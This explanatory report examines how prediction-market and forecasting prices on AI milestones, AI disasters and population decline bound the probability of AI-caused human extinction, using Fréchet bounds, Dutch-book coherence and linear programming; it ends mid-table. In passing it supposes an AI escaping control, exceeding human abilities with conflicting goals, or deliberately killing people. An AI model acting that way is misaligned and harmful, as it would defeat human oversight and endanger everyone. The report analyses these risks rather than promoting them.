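# What market prices on AI milestones and incidents imply about the probability of human extinction

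## Why extinction has no usable price and what is priced instead

On a prediction market, people trade contracts about future events. A contract usually pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so someone who gives the event a 30% chance should be willing to pay up to about 30 cents. People who never trade can read the price as a forecast. The two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month, according to a survey in Asterisk (2026), and journalists increasingly quote their odds.

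No exchange can offer a meaningful price on human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), because if it happened, nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. Exchanges can price events that might come earlier, such as a company's announcement that it has built AI as capable as a person, or an AI accident that kills thousands. The rules of probability relate the odds of these events to the odds of extinction. Some of these relations exclude a range of values for the odds of extinction, but many constrain them only loosely.

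Interest in estimates of the probability of human extinction grew sharply in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. These are personal judgements, made without a trader's risk of losing money by misjudging the odds. Axios also notes that people inside a lab can use "10%" to mean that they are enormously uncertain.

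### From a price to a probability

A contract's Yes side pays a dollar if the event happens and its No side pays a dollar otherwise, so buying No at 40 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 60. Buyers usually offer less for Yes than sellers ask, so Yes has two prices, and the displayed probability is usually their midpoint. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed Yes at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 cents for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion at the company's stock-market debut. Anyone selling Yes would therefore have received 62.7 cents, and the page showed 65.5%, halfway between 62.7 and 68.3.

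The gap between buying and selling prices matters little for mid-range probabilities, but near zero it can exceed the estimate itself. For a valuation under $1.25 trillion, Polymarket offered Yes at 2.4 cents and No at 99.4 cents, so the displayed 1.5% could mean anything from 0.6% to 2.4%, a fourfold range. Some public forecasts of extinction fall in that range.

### Why a "yes" on extinction pays nobody

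Suppose an exchange sold a contract on human extinction before 2030, with Yes at 10 cents and No at 90 cents, and a trader believed the true chance was 20%. Yes would be worthless to her, although her estimate would normally make it worth 20 cents, because it would pay its dollar only if she and the exchange no longer existed. No would pay a dollar in every outcome in which she could spend it. Traders therefore do best by buying No however likely they think extinction is, and their buying pushes the price of Yes towards zero.

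*Prediction markets have an Anthropic bias to deal with* ("Anthropic" refers to the effect of observers' survival, not the company) suggests that this bias is a large part of why neither Polymarket nor Kalshi lists an extinction market. The post argues that the threat of extinction also distorts the prices of related events, though only slightly for contracts that expire within a year.

Two people who trust each other can bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum once the deadline has passed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is highly likely to cause human extinction, made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether AI would destroy the world before 2030. The terms are weak evidence of the probability anyone assigns to extinction. In a comment on Econlib (2017), Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets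 in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, and that he wanted to exploit both records. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view on his part.

Yudkowsky also tried to build a public market that avoids the problem. On Manifold, where users trade mainly in a play currency called mana, he asked whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 and set the question to close in 2027 without an answer. As *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains, the site then returns the traders' mana. Until that date, a trader who bought Yes at 13% can sell at 20% if opinion shifts, and can use the profit before any extinction happens.

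In early 2025 this market stood at 13%, against 5% for a similar question by another user, Martin Randall, that resolves only once the outcome is known. The post offers two explanations for the gap. Traders on Randall's market have a reason to favour No, and people who share Yudkowsky's outlook are more likely to come across his question. The two prices alone don't show how much of the gap each effect explains.

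The early close does not anchor the price either, because on the last day before cancellation nothing a trader can earn depends on whether AI will kill anyone. Earlier profits depend on what later buyers will pay, and those buyers' profits don't depend on extinction either. The 13% was even stranger beside the site's markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, which all stood between 12% and 13%, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. Taken literally, these prices put practically all the risk before 2030 and almost none in the following 120 years. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a collection of such questions, fairly described markets whose Yes side cannot benefit, saying they "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls".

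### Marginal, joint and conditional probabilities

Trading on precursors is more promising. A precursor M is an event that forecasters think is relevant to extinction and that a market can settle while people are alive to collect. The price of a contract that pays if M happens, regardless of other events, is a *marginal price* and represents the probability P(M). The price of a contract that pays only if several named events all happen is a *joint price*.

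A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given another, and it follows from the other two:

P(N | M) = P(M and N) / P(M)

If a contract on event M costs 20 cents and a contract on both M and N costs 5 cents, the prices imply a 25% chance of N given M. This calculation doesn't work if N is extinction. The joint contract would pay only when nobody could collect, so it has no usable price. The probability of extinction given some precursor is a *conditional link*, and no market supplies it in this way.

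Probabilities also have to be *coherent*, meaning that no combination of bets at those odds loses for certain. Manifold's prices violated this slightly in early 2025. In a series of questions about AI disasters before 2029, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found 55% on at least 1,000 deaths and 56% on at least 10,000, although every disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. If each winning bet paid one dollar, and ignoring the gap between buying and selling prices, a trader could buy Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and No on 10,000 deaths for 44 cents, spending 99 cents on two bets of which at least one would pay a dollar.

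| Deaths in the disaster | Yes on 1,000 pays | No on 10,000 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 10,000 or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader gets back at least a dollar in every case, so whoever took the other side of both bets loses at least a cent. On a busy exchange, someone would soon trade to make that profit, which would make the prices consistent again, but these questions had fewer than 15 traders each. Even consistent prices could still be wrong about the world.

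### The event in question

We need an exact definition of extinction to relate market prices to it. This report defines it as the event, E, that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The wording comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study of the questions that AI experts find most informative about catastrophic risk. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the same wording.

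Under the fine print, which *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes, an event counts as caused by AI if it would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the preceding year. The AI need not act on its own initiative, so a pandemic that people start deliberately would qualify if they could hardly have made the pathogen without AI.

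E also falls short of literal extinction, because a few thousand people might survive. The same post cites a meta-analysis in which the median estimate of a species' minimum viable population was 4,169, so those survivors might not last long.

Metaculus users gave E a 2% chance in late October 2025, with 76 people forecasting. In mid-November 2025, about 1,700 forecasters gave a 1% chance to *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers every cause. If AI drives humanity to extinction before 2100, both events have happened, so E can occur without extinction only if some people survive until 2100. Together, the two forecasts imply that such survival accounts for at least half of E's probability. Rounding may explain much of the gap between the forecasts, since 1.5% and 1.4% would appear as 2% and 1%. The two groups of forecasters also differ greatly in size.

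Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, showed Manifold's "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. That is seven times the Metaculus figure for E, although the Manifold event sounds stricter. The incentive to buy No should make Manifold's price too low, so it cannot explain why the price is higher than the Metaculus figure. Manifold may attract a different crowd, or the long wait may keep the price up, because a trader who thinks 14% is absurd must tie up mana until 2100 to profit from betting No.

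### What the platforms offer

Real-money trading on AI is small and mostly concerns the near future. Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in volume on questions such as which lab will have the top model on a given date. Markets on other kinds of risk, the largest category being geopolitics, had $3.8 billion in volume. About 90% of Kalshi's volume came from sport.

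The real-money contracts closest to the subject of human extinction are on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as smart as a person. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a trading app that carries Kalshi's contracts, showed prices of 15% for AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A few months earlier, The Information had reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during 2026, so the odds for that year had hardly moved.

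Kalshi's contract resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source that verifies the outcome. Yes holders would be paid in full if the announcement were premature, but would get nothing if OpenAI built even the most dangerous kind of system and did not announce it. The 44% is therefore the price of a company's statement, and relating it to E requires first working out how the statement relates to the technology.

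Manifold's contracts come closer to the harm itself. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a ladder of questions that share one wording and differ only in the number of deaths. In April 2025 the prices were:

| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
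| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

These prices fall as the death toll rises, as they must to be consistent. But trading is thin, and the ten-million question had only nine traders. The definition of a disaster also differs from the one in E. The AI must have acted in a way that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement, and deaths do not count if it was correctly following an authorised human's orders. If a government used AI to build a weapon and the weapon killed nearly everyone in 2035, E would have happened, but every question could resolve to No under the written rules. When a user asked about a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen, the questions' creator replied that he had not yet decided.

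Small changes in wording go with large differences in price. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, the question about at least a million deaths requires the AI's actions to be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators. In February 2026 its eight traders put 15% on such an event before 2040, compared with the ladder's 25% ten months earlier. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that a broader question, which counted human misuse of AI and accepted $100 billion of damage in place of a million deaths, stood at 32% even with a 2030 deadline.

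Markets on the deadliest incidents again have the problem that traders can't be paid if everyone dies. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur in under three months, had a price of 5% and seven traders. One commenter (apparently Yudkowsky, judging by the reply) objected that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. On that view, the traders were pricing only the case in which about half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

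A few questions cover the missing conditional links directly. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders bet on E, in the same wording, under eight conditions. In May 2026 the probabilities ranged from 4%, if an AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and the response is not insufficient, to 66%, if the response is insufficient. Two people had traded by then. Like the direct questions about extinction, these cannot reward anyone for correctly betting Yes.

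Metaculus avoids some of these difficulties because it has no trading. Its users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, so a distant deadline ties up no money. It can host questions about E itself, and it runs a series on global catastrophes and their causes. But without trading, nobody can profit by spotting two forecasts that contradict each other. A forecaster who gave E too low a probability would also never receive the bad score.

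The usable prices are therefore marginal prices on events that leave people alive to collect. Some are backed by real money, and many come from markets with only a handful of participants. Which values of P(E) do these prices rule out?

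## Bounds from single prices: the Boole–Fréchet inequalities

A marginal price covers one event, so it can restrict P(E) only through a logical relation between that event and E. For example, if one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more probable than the other. The general rules are called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and the limits they set are the *Fréchet bounds*. Given the separate probabilities of several events, the bounds are the lowest and highest possible probabilities that all of them happen, or that at least one does.

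### Two events

Imagine a line 100 centimetres long and a pin that is equally likely to land anywhere on it. Event A has probability 0.5, so we give it a 50-centimetre stretch of the line, and A happens if the pin lands there. Event B has probability 0.7 and gets a 70-centimetre stretch. Both happen if the pin lands where the stretches overlap. The probabilities fix the lengths of the stretches but not their positions. In Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds*, a demon slides the stretches along the line to make the overlap as small or as large as possible.

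| Demon's aim | A covers | B covers | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 0 to 50 cm | 30 to 100 cm | 20 cm | 100 cm |
| Largest overlap | 0 to 50 cm | 0 to 70 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |

For the smallest overlap, the demon pushes A to the left end and B to the right end. Together the stretches measure 120 centimetres and the line has only 100, so at least 20 must overlap. If they had measured less than 100 together, the demon could have kept them apart. For the largest overlap, both stretches start at the left end and the shorter one lies entirely inside the longer. In general:

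max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

These bounds can be wide, as two of the contracts described earlier show. Kalshi's traders put 44% on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, and Manifold's put 60% on an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2040. If we ignore the year between the two prices, the probability that both events happen could be anything from 4% to 44%. At 4%, the disaster would be much less likely with the announcement than without it, while at 44% it would be certain given the announcement.

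### Any number of events

With more than two events, the lower bound is easier to find from the probabilities that the events don't happen. Suppose three contracts cost 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the events fail to happen with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum, 0.6, which it reaches if no two failures coincide. The probability that all three events happen is therefore at least 0.4. It is at most 0.7, because all three can't happen more often than the least likely one.

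The same argument works for n events with probabilities p, whose sum is Σp:

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min p

max p ≤ P(any) ≤ min(1, Σp)

The second line follows from the same picture. Together, the coloured stretches cover the most length when they lie end to end and the least when they all lie inside the longest one.

These bounds cannot be improved without further information. The demon can reach either end of each range, and as the stretches slide from one arrangement to the other, the overlap passes through every value between. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) confirms that the two limits are the only restriction that separate probabilities place on the probability of "all". Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, extends the picture to stacks of overlapping layers and gives formulas for the probability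 that at least k of n events happen. "Any" is the case k = 1 and "all" is the case k = n. For three contracts, the formulas give:

| Prices | All three | At least two | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 |

The bounds also apply to some conditional bets, a type of bet that Manifold's users trade. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) derives them from coherence for events of the form "A, given H", where a bet on A is called off if H does not happen. When such bets are joined by "and", as the paper defines it, the fair price of the combined bet lies between the same two limits.

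### Where the bounds come from

In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole published the limits on the probability that all of several events happen. According to *Fréchet Inequalities* (Mueller and Pearl, 2019), he credited the lower limit for two events to Augustus De Morgan, who had used it to argue that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. Decades earlier, Charles Stanhope had built a device with a pane of red glass that slid over a grey wooden slide, and the dark red area where they overlapped showed the same limit.

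The inequalities are also named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, for his 1935 paper *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*. Mueller and Pearl credit him with showing that the limits for both "all" and "any" are the narrowest possible when only the separate probabilities are known.

The Boole–Fréchet inequalities can bound the probability of joint events that nobody can observe. Suppose 90% of patients die with a treatment and 90% die without it. The treatment could have no effect, or it could kill some patients and save as many others. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so a trial can't directly count the people who would die with the treatment and live without it. The inequalities put their share between 0 and 10%. The joint probability of extinction and some precursor is similarly impossible to measure directly.

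### What independence adds

The bounds are narrow when the prices are close to 0 or 1 and wide in the middle. Two events at 0.5 each could both happen with any probability from 0 to 0.5. Adding events makes matters worse. If n events all have the same price, the lower bound for "all" is above zero only if that price exceeds 1 − 1/n. Prices of 0.9 look high, but ten of them guarantee nothing:

| Number of events | Price each must exceed for a positive lower bound | Bounds on "all" at 0.9 each | "All" if independent |
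|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.12 |

The last column comes from multiplying the prices, which is correct if the events are *independent*, meaning that learning whether some of them happened would not change the probability of the others. Assuming independence gives a single number instead of a range. In *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940), Fréchet called this assumption "so convenient but so narrow" and noted that many mathematicians had been trying to do without it.

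A weaker assumption is *positive dependence*, which means that the events tend to happen together, so the probability that all of them happen is at least the product of their individual probabilities. For five events at 0.9, this raises the lower bound from 0.50 to 0.59 and leaves the upper bound at 0.90. The assumption is plausible for many AI milestones, because faster progress would bring most of them forward, but it fails for others. For example, if two laboratories each have a 40% chance of having the single top-ranked model on a given date, multiplication gives a 16% chance that both will, although only one can.

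We cannot tell from marginal prices which assumption is right. Five contracts can each cost 90 cents whether their events usually fail together or never do, so trading in them doesn't test whether the events are independent. A joint contract would test this, unless one of the events is extinction.

The assumption about dependence matters most for improbable events. If two events each have a 1% chance, multiplying gives a 0.01% chance of both, but the true figure could be 1%, a hundred times higher. Anyone who gets a tiny risk of extinction by multiplying several small probabilities is relying heavily on a judgement about dependence.

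### Necessary, sufficient and correlated precursors

We can now put E and a precursor M on the same line. The price of M implies different bounds on the probability of E depending on whether E's stretch must lie inside M's, M's must lie inside E's, or neither.

If E cannot happen without M, then M is a *necessary precursor* of E. Every outcome that includes E also includes M, so P(E) can be at most P(M). The price of M therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of extinction but no lower bound above zero, because M could happen without E.

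If M is a *sufficient precursor*, meaning that it cannot happen without E happening, then P(E) is at least P(M), so the price of M is a lower bound on P(E).

Usable prices give hardly any lower bounds on the probability of E. A contract must settle while there are people to pay. If billions are still alive then, E has not yet happened, and it is hard to describe an event that would logically guarantee it. Even a runaway AI with a stockpile of lethal pathogens might fail. "AI wipes out humanity before 2060" would guarantee E, but a contract on it has the same payment problem as a contract on E. The only contracts that avoid this problem would pay out to a few thousand survivors.

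Most precursors are *merely correlated* with E, neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and their prices alone exclude no value of P(E). Suppose M costs 20 cents and everyone agrees that M makes extinction more likely. P(E) could be 1%, with every path to extinction passing through M. It could also be 90%, with M making extinction certain and the rest of the risk arising without M. Any other value strictly between 0 and 1 also fits the price and the positive correlation.

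Some published forecasts of precursors are of this kind. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of several "potential precursors of existential risk" over about ten years, including a 22% chance of a large natural pandemic. It counted four such pandemics in the previous century, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS, and humanity survived them all, so a pandemic is not sufficient for extinction. It is not necessary either, since AI could cause extinction without one. A pandemic could weaken the institutions that keep AI under control, but even an excellent forecast of one implies nothing by itself about P(E).

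If E requires M₁, M₂ and M₃, then P(E) can't exceed the probability that all three happen, which can't exceed the lowest of their prices. Two necessary precursors priced at 35% and 40% therefore cap P(E) at 35%. Multiplying the prices to get a cap of 14% would again assume that the precursors are independent. Adding another necessary precursor tightens the cap only if its price is lower than all the others.

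If instead the events together guarantee E, although none does so alone, the lower bound on the probability that all of them happen is also a floor on P(E). With prices of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, P(E) would be at least 40%. Arguments for a high risk of extinction often have this form: if AI exceeds human abilities, has goals that conflict with ours and escapes control, then humanity dies. Market prices would give a floor only if each of those conditions had its own contract and the conditions together guaranteed extinction. For three conditions, the prices would also have to average more than two-thirds for the floor to be above zero.

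### Why most contracts fail the test

To test whether a precursor is necessary, we can try to describe a case in which E happens and the contract resolves to No. One possible case, however unlikely, shows that the precursor is not necessary.

One contract pays out if AGI is announced before October 2028, but E could occur without that announcement. The contract's deadline falls more than 71 years before E's, so AGI could arrive in 2035 and cause extinction in 2040. A laboratory could also build AGI and keep it secret, or lose control of it before announcing anything. And E doesn't require AGI, since a pathogen designed with a more specialised AI model could be enough.

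The first of these gaps is large by forecasters' estimates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the date when a general AI system is first "devised, tested, and publicly announced" was 8 November 2030, so there was about an even chance that it would come later. Moving the contract's deadline to 2100 would close this gap but leave the other two.

If the price of the 2028 contract were 30%, the most we could correctly conclude is:

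P(E) ≤ 0.30 + P(E and no announcement by October 2028)

The last term is the probability of the cases that the contract misses. Someone who thinks these cases are very unlikely can treat 30% as a rough cap, but the cap then depends on a personal judgement about extinction that no market provides.

The prices on Manifold's ladder of AI disasters, such as 78% for the lowest rung and 7% for a billion deaths, are not upper bounds on P(E) either, because the ladder stops at 2040 and excludes deaths that an AI causes while following authorised orders.

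### A precursor that is necessary

Contracts on population size do better, because E is defined by population size. One that passes the test is the Metaculus question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), which covers a fall within any period of five years. It is the first in a series whose later questions cover causes and larger losses. The series creator's *some global catastrophic risk estimates* defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in any period of five years or less.

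The proof that E requires this event is short. Suppose no such fall ever happens. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, and after five years more than 90% of that number must remain. After ten years, more than 90% of 90% must remain, and so on. There are fifteen five-year periods between 2025 and 2100, so the population in 2100 would be more than:

8.2 billion × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 billion

The minimum is at least as high at any earlier date, because there has been less time to lose people. The definition includes periods shorter than five years, so a larger fall within part of a five-year period would also count. Without a 10% fall, the population therefore stays far above 5,000 and E cannot happen. So if E happens, a 10% fall happens too.

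The 10% threshold is far lower than it needs to be. If every five-year loss stayed just under 10%, the population would take about 680 years to shrink from 8.2 billion to 5,000. To shrink that much by 2100, it would have to fall by more than 60% in at least one period of five years or less. Such a fall is therefore also necessary for E, and a contract on a 60% fall would cap P(E) at least as tightly as the 10% question does, because every 60% fall is also a 10% fall.

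In October 2025, 413 forecasters gave the 10% question a 35% chance. Anyone who accepts this figure must put P(E) at 35% or lower. This cap is compatible with the 2% that Metaculus users gave E and with Hinton's 10% to 20%. But anyone who thinks AI will more likely than not reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 must consider 35% too low.

The cap is high because the question covers many other outcomes. A nuclear war or an ordinary pandemic could kill 10% of humanity without AI being involved, and an AI disaster could kill a billion people and leave seven billion alive. Forecasters also disagree widely about the cap. When Tamay's question stood at the same 35% in August 2025, the range displayed beside it ran from 10% to 60%, and each forecaster is committed to their own estimate as a cap.

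The cap also depends on whether the forecasters counted the cases in which nobody is left to score the forecasts. These cases include E, so ignoring them would make both the forecast and the cap too low.

### Extinction by several routes

People often divide the risk of extinction by cause. Extinction is then an "any" event, since one route is enough, and its probability lies between that of the most likely route and the sum of the probabilities of all routes. *some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 that can be used in this calculation. They cover the period up to 2100 and are weighted by the forecasters' track records. "Near-extinction" here means a loss of at least 95% of the population within 25 years, including at least 10% within five years.

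| Cause | Catastrophe (10% fall) | Near-extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | not given |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geo-engineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| **Lowest possible total** | **6.16%** | **3.39%** |
| **Highest possible total** | **12.70%** | **3.66%** |

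The near-extinction range is narrow because AI accounts for most of the sum. The total can vary by only 0.27 percentage points, depending on whether the other risks tend to occur together with the AI risk or separately.

The post gives totals of about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction. Neither total is possible with these figures for the individual causes, however the causes depend on each other. The totals are probably left over from the first version of the post in June 2022, when the figure for near-extinction from AI was 1.56%. The author calculated them by assuming the causes are independent, but acknowledged that this was probably inappropriate because one catastrophe could make another more likely.

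If the catastrophes were independent, the table's figures would give about a 12.2% probability of at least one, close to the highest possible value. If they tend to occur together, the true probability is lower because more of the cases overlap. The probability that all of them occur is then higher than the product of their individual probabilities. A mistaken assumption of independence can therefore bias an estimate in either direction, depending on whether the outcome requires all of several things to go wrong or just one.

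The 12.7% also conflicts with the 35% from the direct question two years later, since the table has a row for other risks and should cover every cause. Opinions may have changed, and the 35% is the ordinary community forecast, which isn't weighted by track record. Commenters on the post also point out that different people answer the different questions. But taken at face value, the 2023 figures would cap P(E) at 12.7%, about a third of the cap from the direct question.

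E could happen by several routes, such as an engineered pandemic, a war that AI helps to start, or an AI that deliberately kills people. These routes have no usable prices either, but markets can price an early stage of each one. If every route has its own necessary precursor and the list of routes is complete, then P(E) is at most the sum of the precursors' prices. Precursors at 20%, 15% and 10% would cap P(E) at 45%, which is a looser bound than the 35% from the population question alone. To be complete, the list would also have to cover routes that nobody has thought of, and no one can write a contract on the early stages of those.

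## The tightest bounds from any set of prices

A forecaster who wants to bound P(E) may have dozens of prices, some on single events and some on combinations. The Boole–Fréchet inequalities use only the probabilities of the single events, so they ignore any further information in the joint prices. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that covers any mixture of contracts, and the logician Theodore Hailperin showed how to calculate the tightest bounds.

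### De Finetti's theorem

In a 1931 essay, de Finetti imagined a bookmaker who quotes a price for every bet and must let any customer buy or sell at that price. A person making a single bet may ask for better odds because she dislikes risk. The bookmaker can't protect himself this way, because if he sets a price high to deter buyers, customers can sell to him at that price. If his prices break the rules of probability in any way, a customer who notices can combine bets so that the bookmaker loses whatever happens. Philosophers call such a combination a *Dutch book*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem. De Finetti also proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules.

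His later theorem, the *fundamental theorem of prevision*, is about a contract that has no price yet. *Prevision* was his word for the price that a person considers fair. If the prices of some contracts are coherent, a new contract has a lowest and a highest price that are coherent with them. Every price in between is also coherent, and every price outside that range allows a Dutch book.

Sometimes the range is a single point. If a contract on M₁ costs 60 cents and a contract on both M₁ and M₂ costs 20 cents, then a contract on M₁ without M₂ must cost 40 cents. The range can also run from 0 to 1, as it does for E when the only price is for a precursor that is merely correlated with E.

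De Finetti did not think that a wide range makes the probability itself vague. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, recount that he and the statistician Leonard Savage compared the probability to the area of a triangle when only the longest and shortest sides are known. If these sides measure 5 and 4 centimetres, the area is between about 7.8 and 9.2 square centimetres. The triangle has one area, but the two lengths don't determine it. Similarly, a forecaster can hold a definite opinion about E when the prices leave a wide range, but she must base it on something other than the prices.

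### Hailperin's method

In 1965 Hailperin showed that the range can be found by *linear programming*, a standard technique for making a quantity as large or as small as possible when every constraint is a sum. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, describe the method. Its building blocks are *atoms*, and each atom is one complete combination of yes and no answers to all the questions. There are four steps:

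1. List all the atoms.
2. Delete those that are logically impossible.
3. Write each price as the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which that contract pays.
4. Find the smallest and the largest value of P(E) that these equations allow.

For example, let M₁ be the event that the world's population is below 8 billion at some time before 2100, and let M₂ be the event that it falls by at least 10% within five years or less before 2100. Both are necessary for E. The population is above 8 billion now, so it can't reach 5,000 without first falling below 8 billion, and we have already seen that it can't reach 5,000 by 2100 without such a 10% fall. Suppose that a contract on M₁ costs 60 cents and one on M₂ costs 30 cents (both prices are invented).

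Three questions give eight atoms. Three of these are impossible, because in them E happens while M₁, M₂ or both do not. Five remain:

| Atom | M₁ | M₂ | E | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI kills nearly everyone |
| b | Yes | Yes | No | A pandemic cuts the population from 9 billion to 7 billion |
| c | Yes | No | No | Low birth rates slowly shrink the population |
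| d | No | Yes | No | A war cuts the population from 10 billion to 8.5 billion |
| e | No | No | No | The population grows steadily |

If each letter also stands for the probability of its atom, the constraints are:

a + b + c + d + e = 1

a + b + c = 0.6

a + b + d = 0.3

P(E) equals a, and no probability can be negative. The third equation therefore limits a to at most 0.3, which it reaches if b and d are both zero. a can also be zero, if b is 0.3. The bounds on P(E) are thus 0 and 0.3. Taking the lower of the two prices gives the same upper bound.

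Now add a joint contract that pays only if M₁ and M₂ both happen, at a price of 20 cents. It supplies a fourth equation:

a + b = 0.2

This fixes c at 0.4, d at 0.1 and e at 0.3. The remaining 0.2 can be split between a and b in any way, so P(E) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

| Atom | Highest P(E), two prices | Lowest P(E), two prices | Highest P(E), joint price added | Lowest P(E), joint price added |
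|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| e | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The joint price lowers the cap because it fixes how much M₁ and M₂ overlap, which the separate prices leave open. The separate prices are consistent with any joint price from 0 to 30 cents, and it would have been 18 cents if M₁ and M₂ were independent. A joint price of 30 cents would not have lowered the cap, while a price of 5 cents would have lowered it to 5%. At 35 cents, d would have to be −0.05, so no probabilities would fit all the prices.

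The middle of the range is not a good estimate of the probability of extinction. Adding the joint contract would lower it from 15% to 10%, although the contract's price contains no information about how often a disaster of this kind ends in extinction. Both ranges include 1%, and neither gives any reason to prefer 10% to 1%.

### The cheapest hedge

The cap of 20% corresponds to the 20 cents it costs to insure against a claim on E. Suppose someone will pay 25 cents for a contract on E. A trader can sell them one, buy the joint contract for 20 cents and keep the other 5 cents. If E happens, she owes a dollar, but M₁ and M₂ must also have happened, so the joint contract pays her a dollar.

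| Outcome | Kept at the start | Joint contract pays | Owed on E | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | $0.05 | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| M₁ and M₂ happen, but not E | $0.05 | $1 | $0 | $1.05 |
| At most one of M₁ and M₂ happens | $0.05 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

She gains in every outcome, so 25 cents is not a coherent price for E. The joint contract is a *hedge* for E, meaning it pays at least as much as the contract on E in every outcome. M₁ and M₂ are each hedges on their own too, but they cost more, at 60 and 30 cents.

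Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, proves that for any new contract, the highest coherent price is the cost of the cheapest hedge, and the lowest is the cost of the most expensive portfolio that never pays more than the contract does.

In the example, no hedge costs less than 20 cents. When a is 0.2, the probabilities in the table fit all three prices, so under them every portfolio of these contracts costs exactly what it pays on average. A hedge pays at least as much as the contract on E in every outcome, so under these probabilities it pays at least 20 cents on average, and therefore costs at least 20 cents.

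The cheapest hedge may combine several contracts. Suppose E has three necessary precursors, a contract on each one costs 60 cents, and a joint contract on any two costs 30 cents. Any one of the joint contracts is a hedge for E, which caps its probability at 30%. A trader can lower this cap by setting aside a dollar, buying all three joint contracts for 90 cents and selling the three single contracts for $1.80. If we ignore interest on the dollar, this hedge costs her 10 cents, so the cap falls to 10%.

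| Precursors that happen | Cash | Joint contracts pay | Owed on single contracts | Portfolio pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
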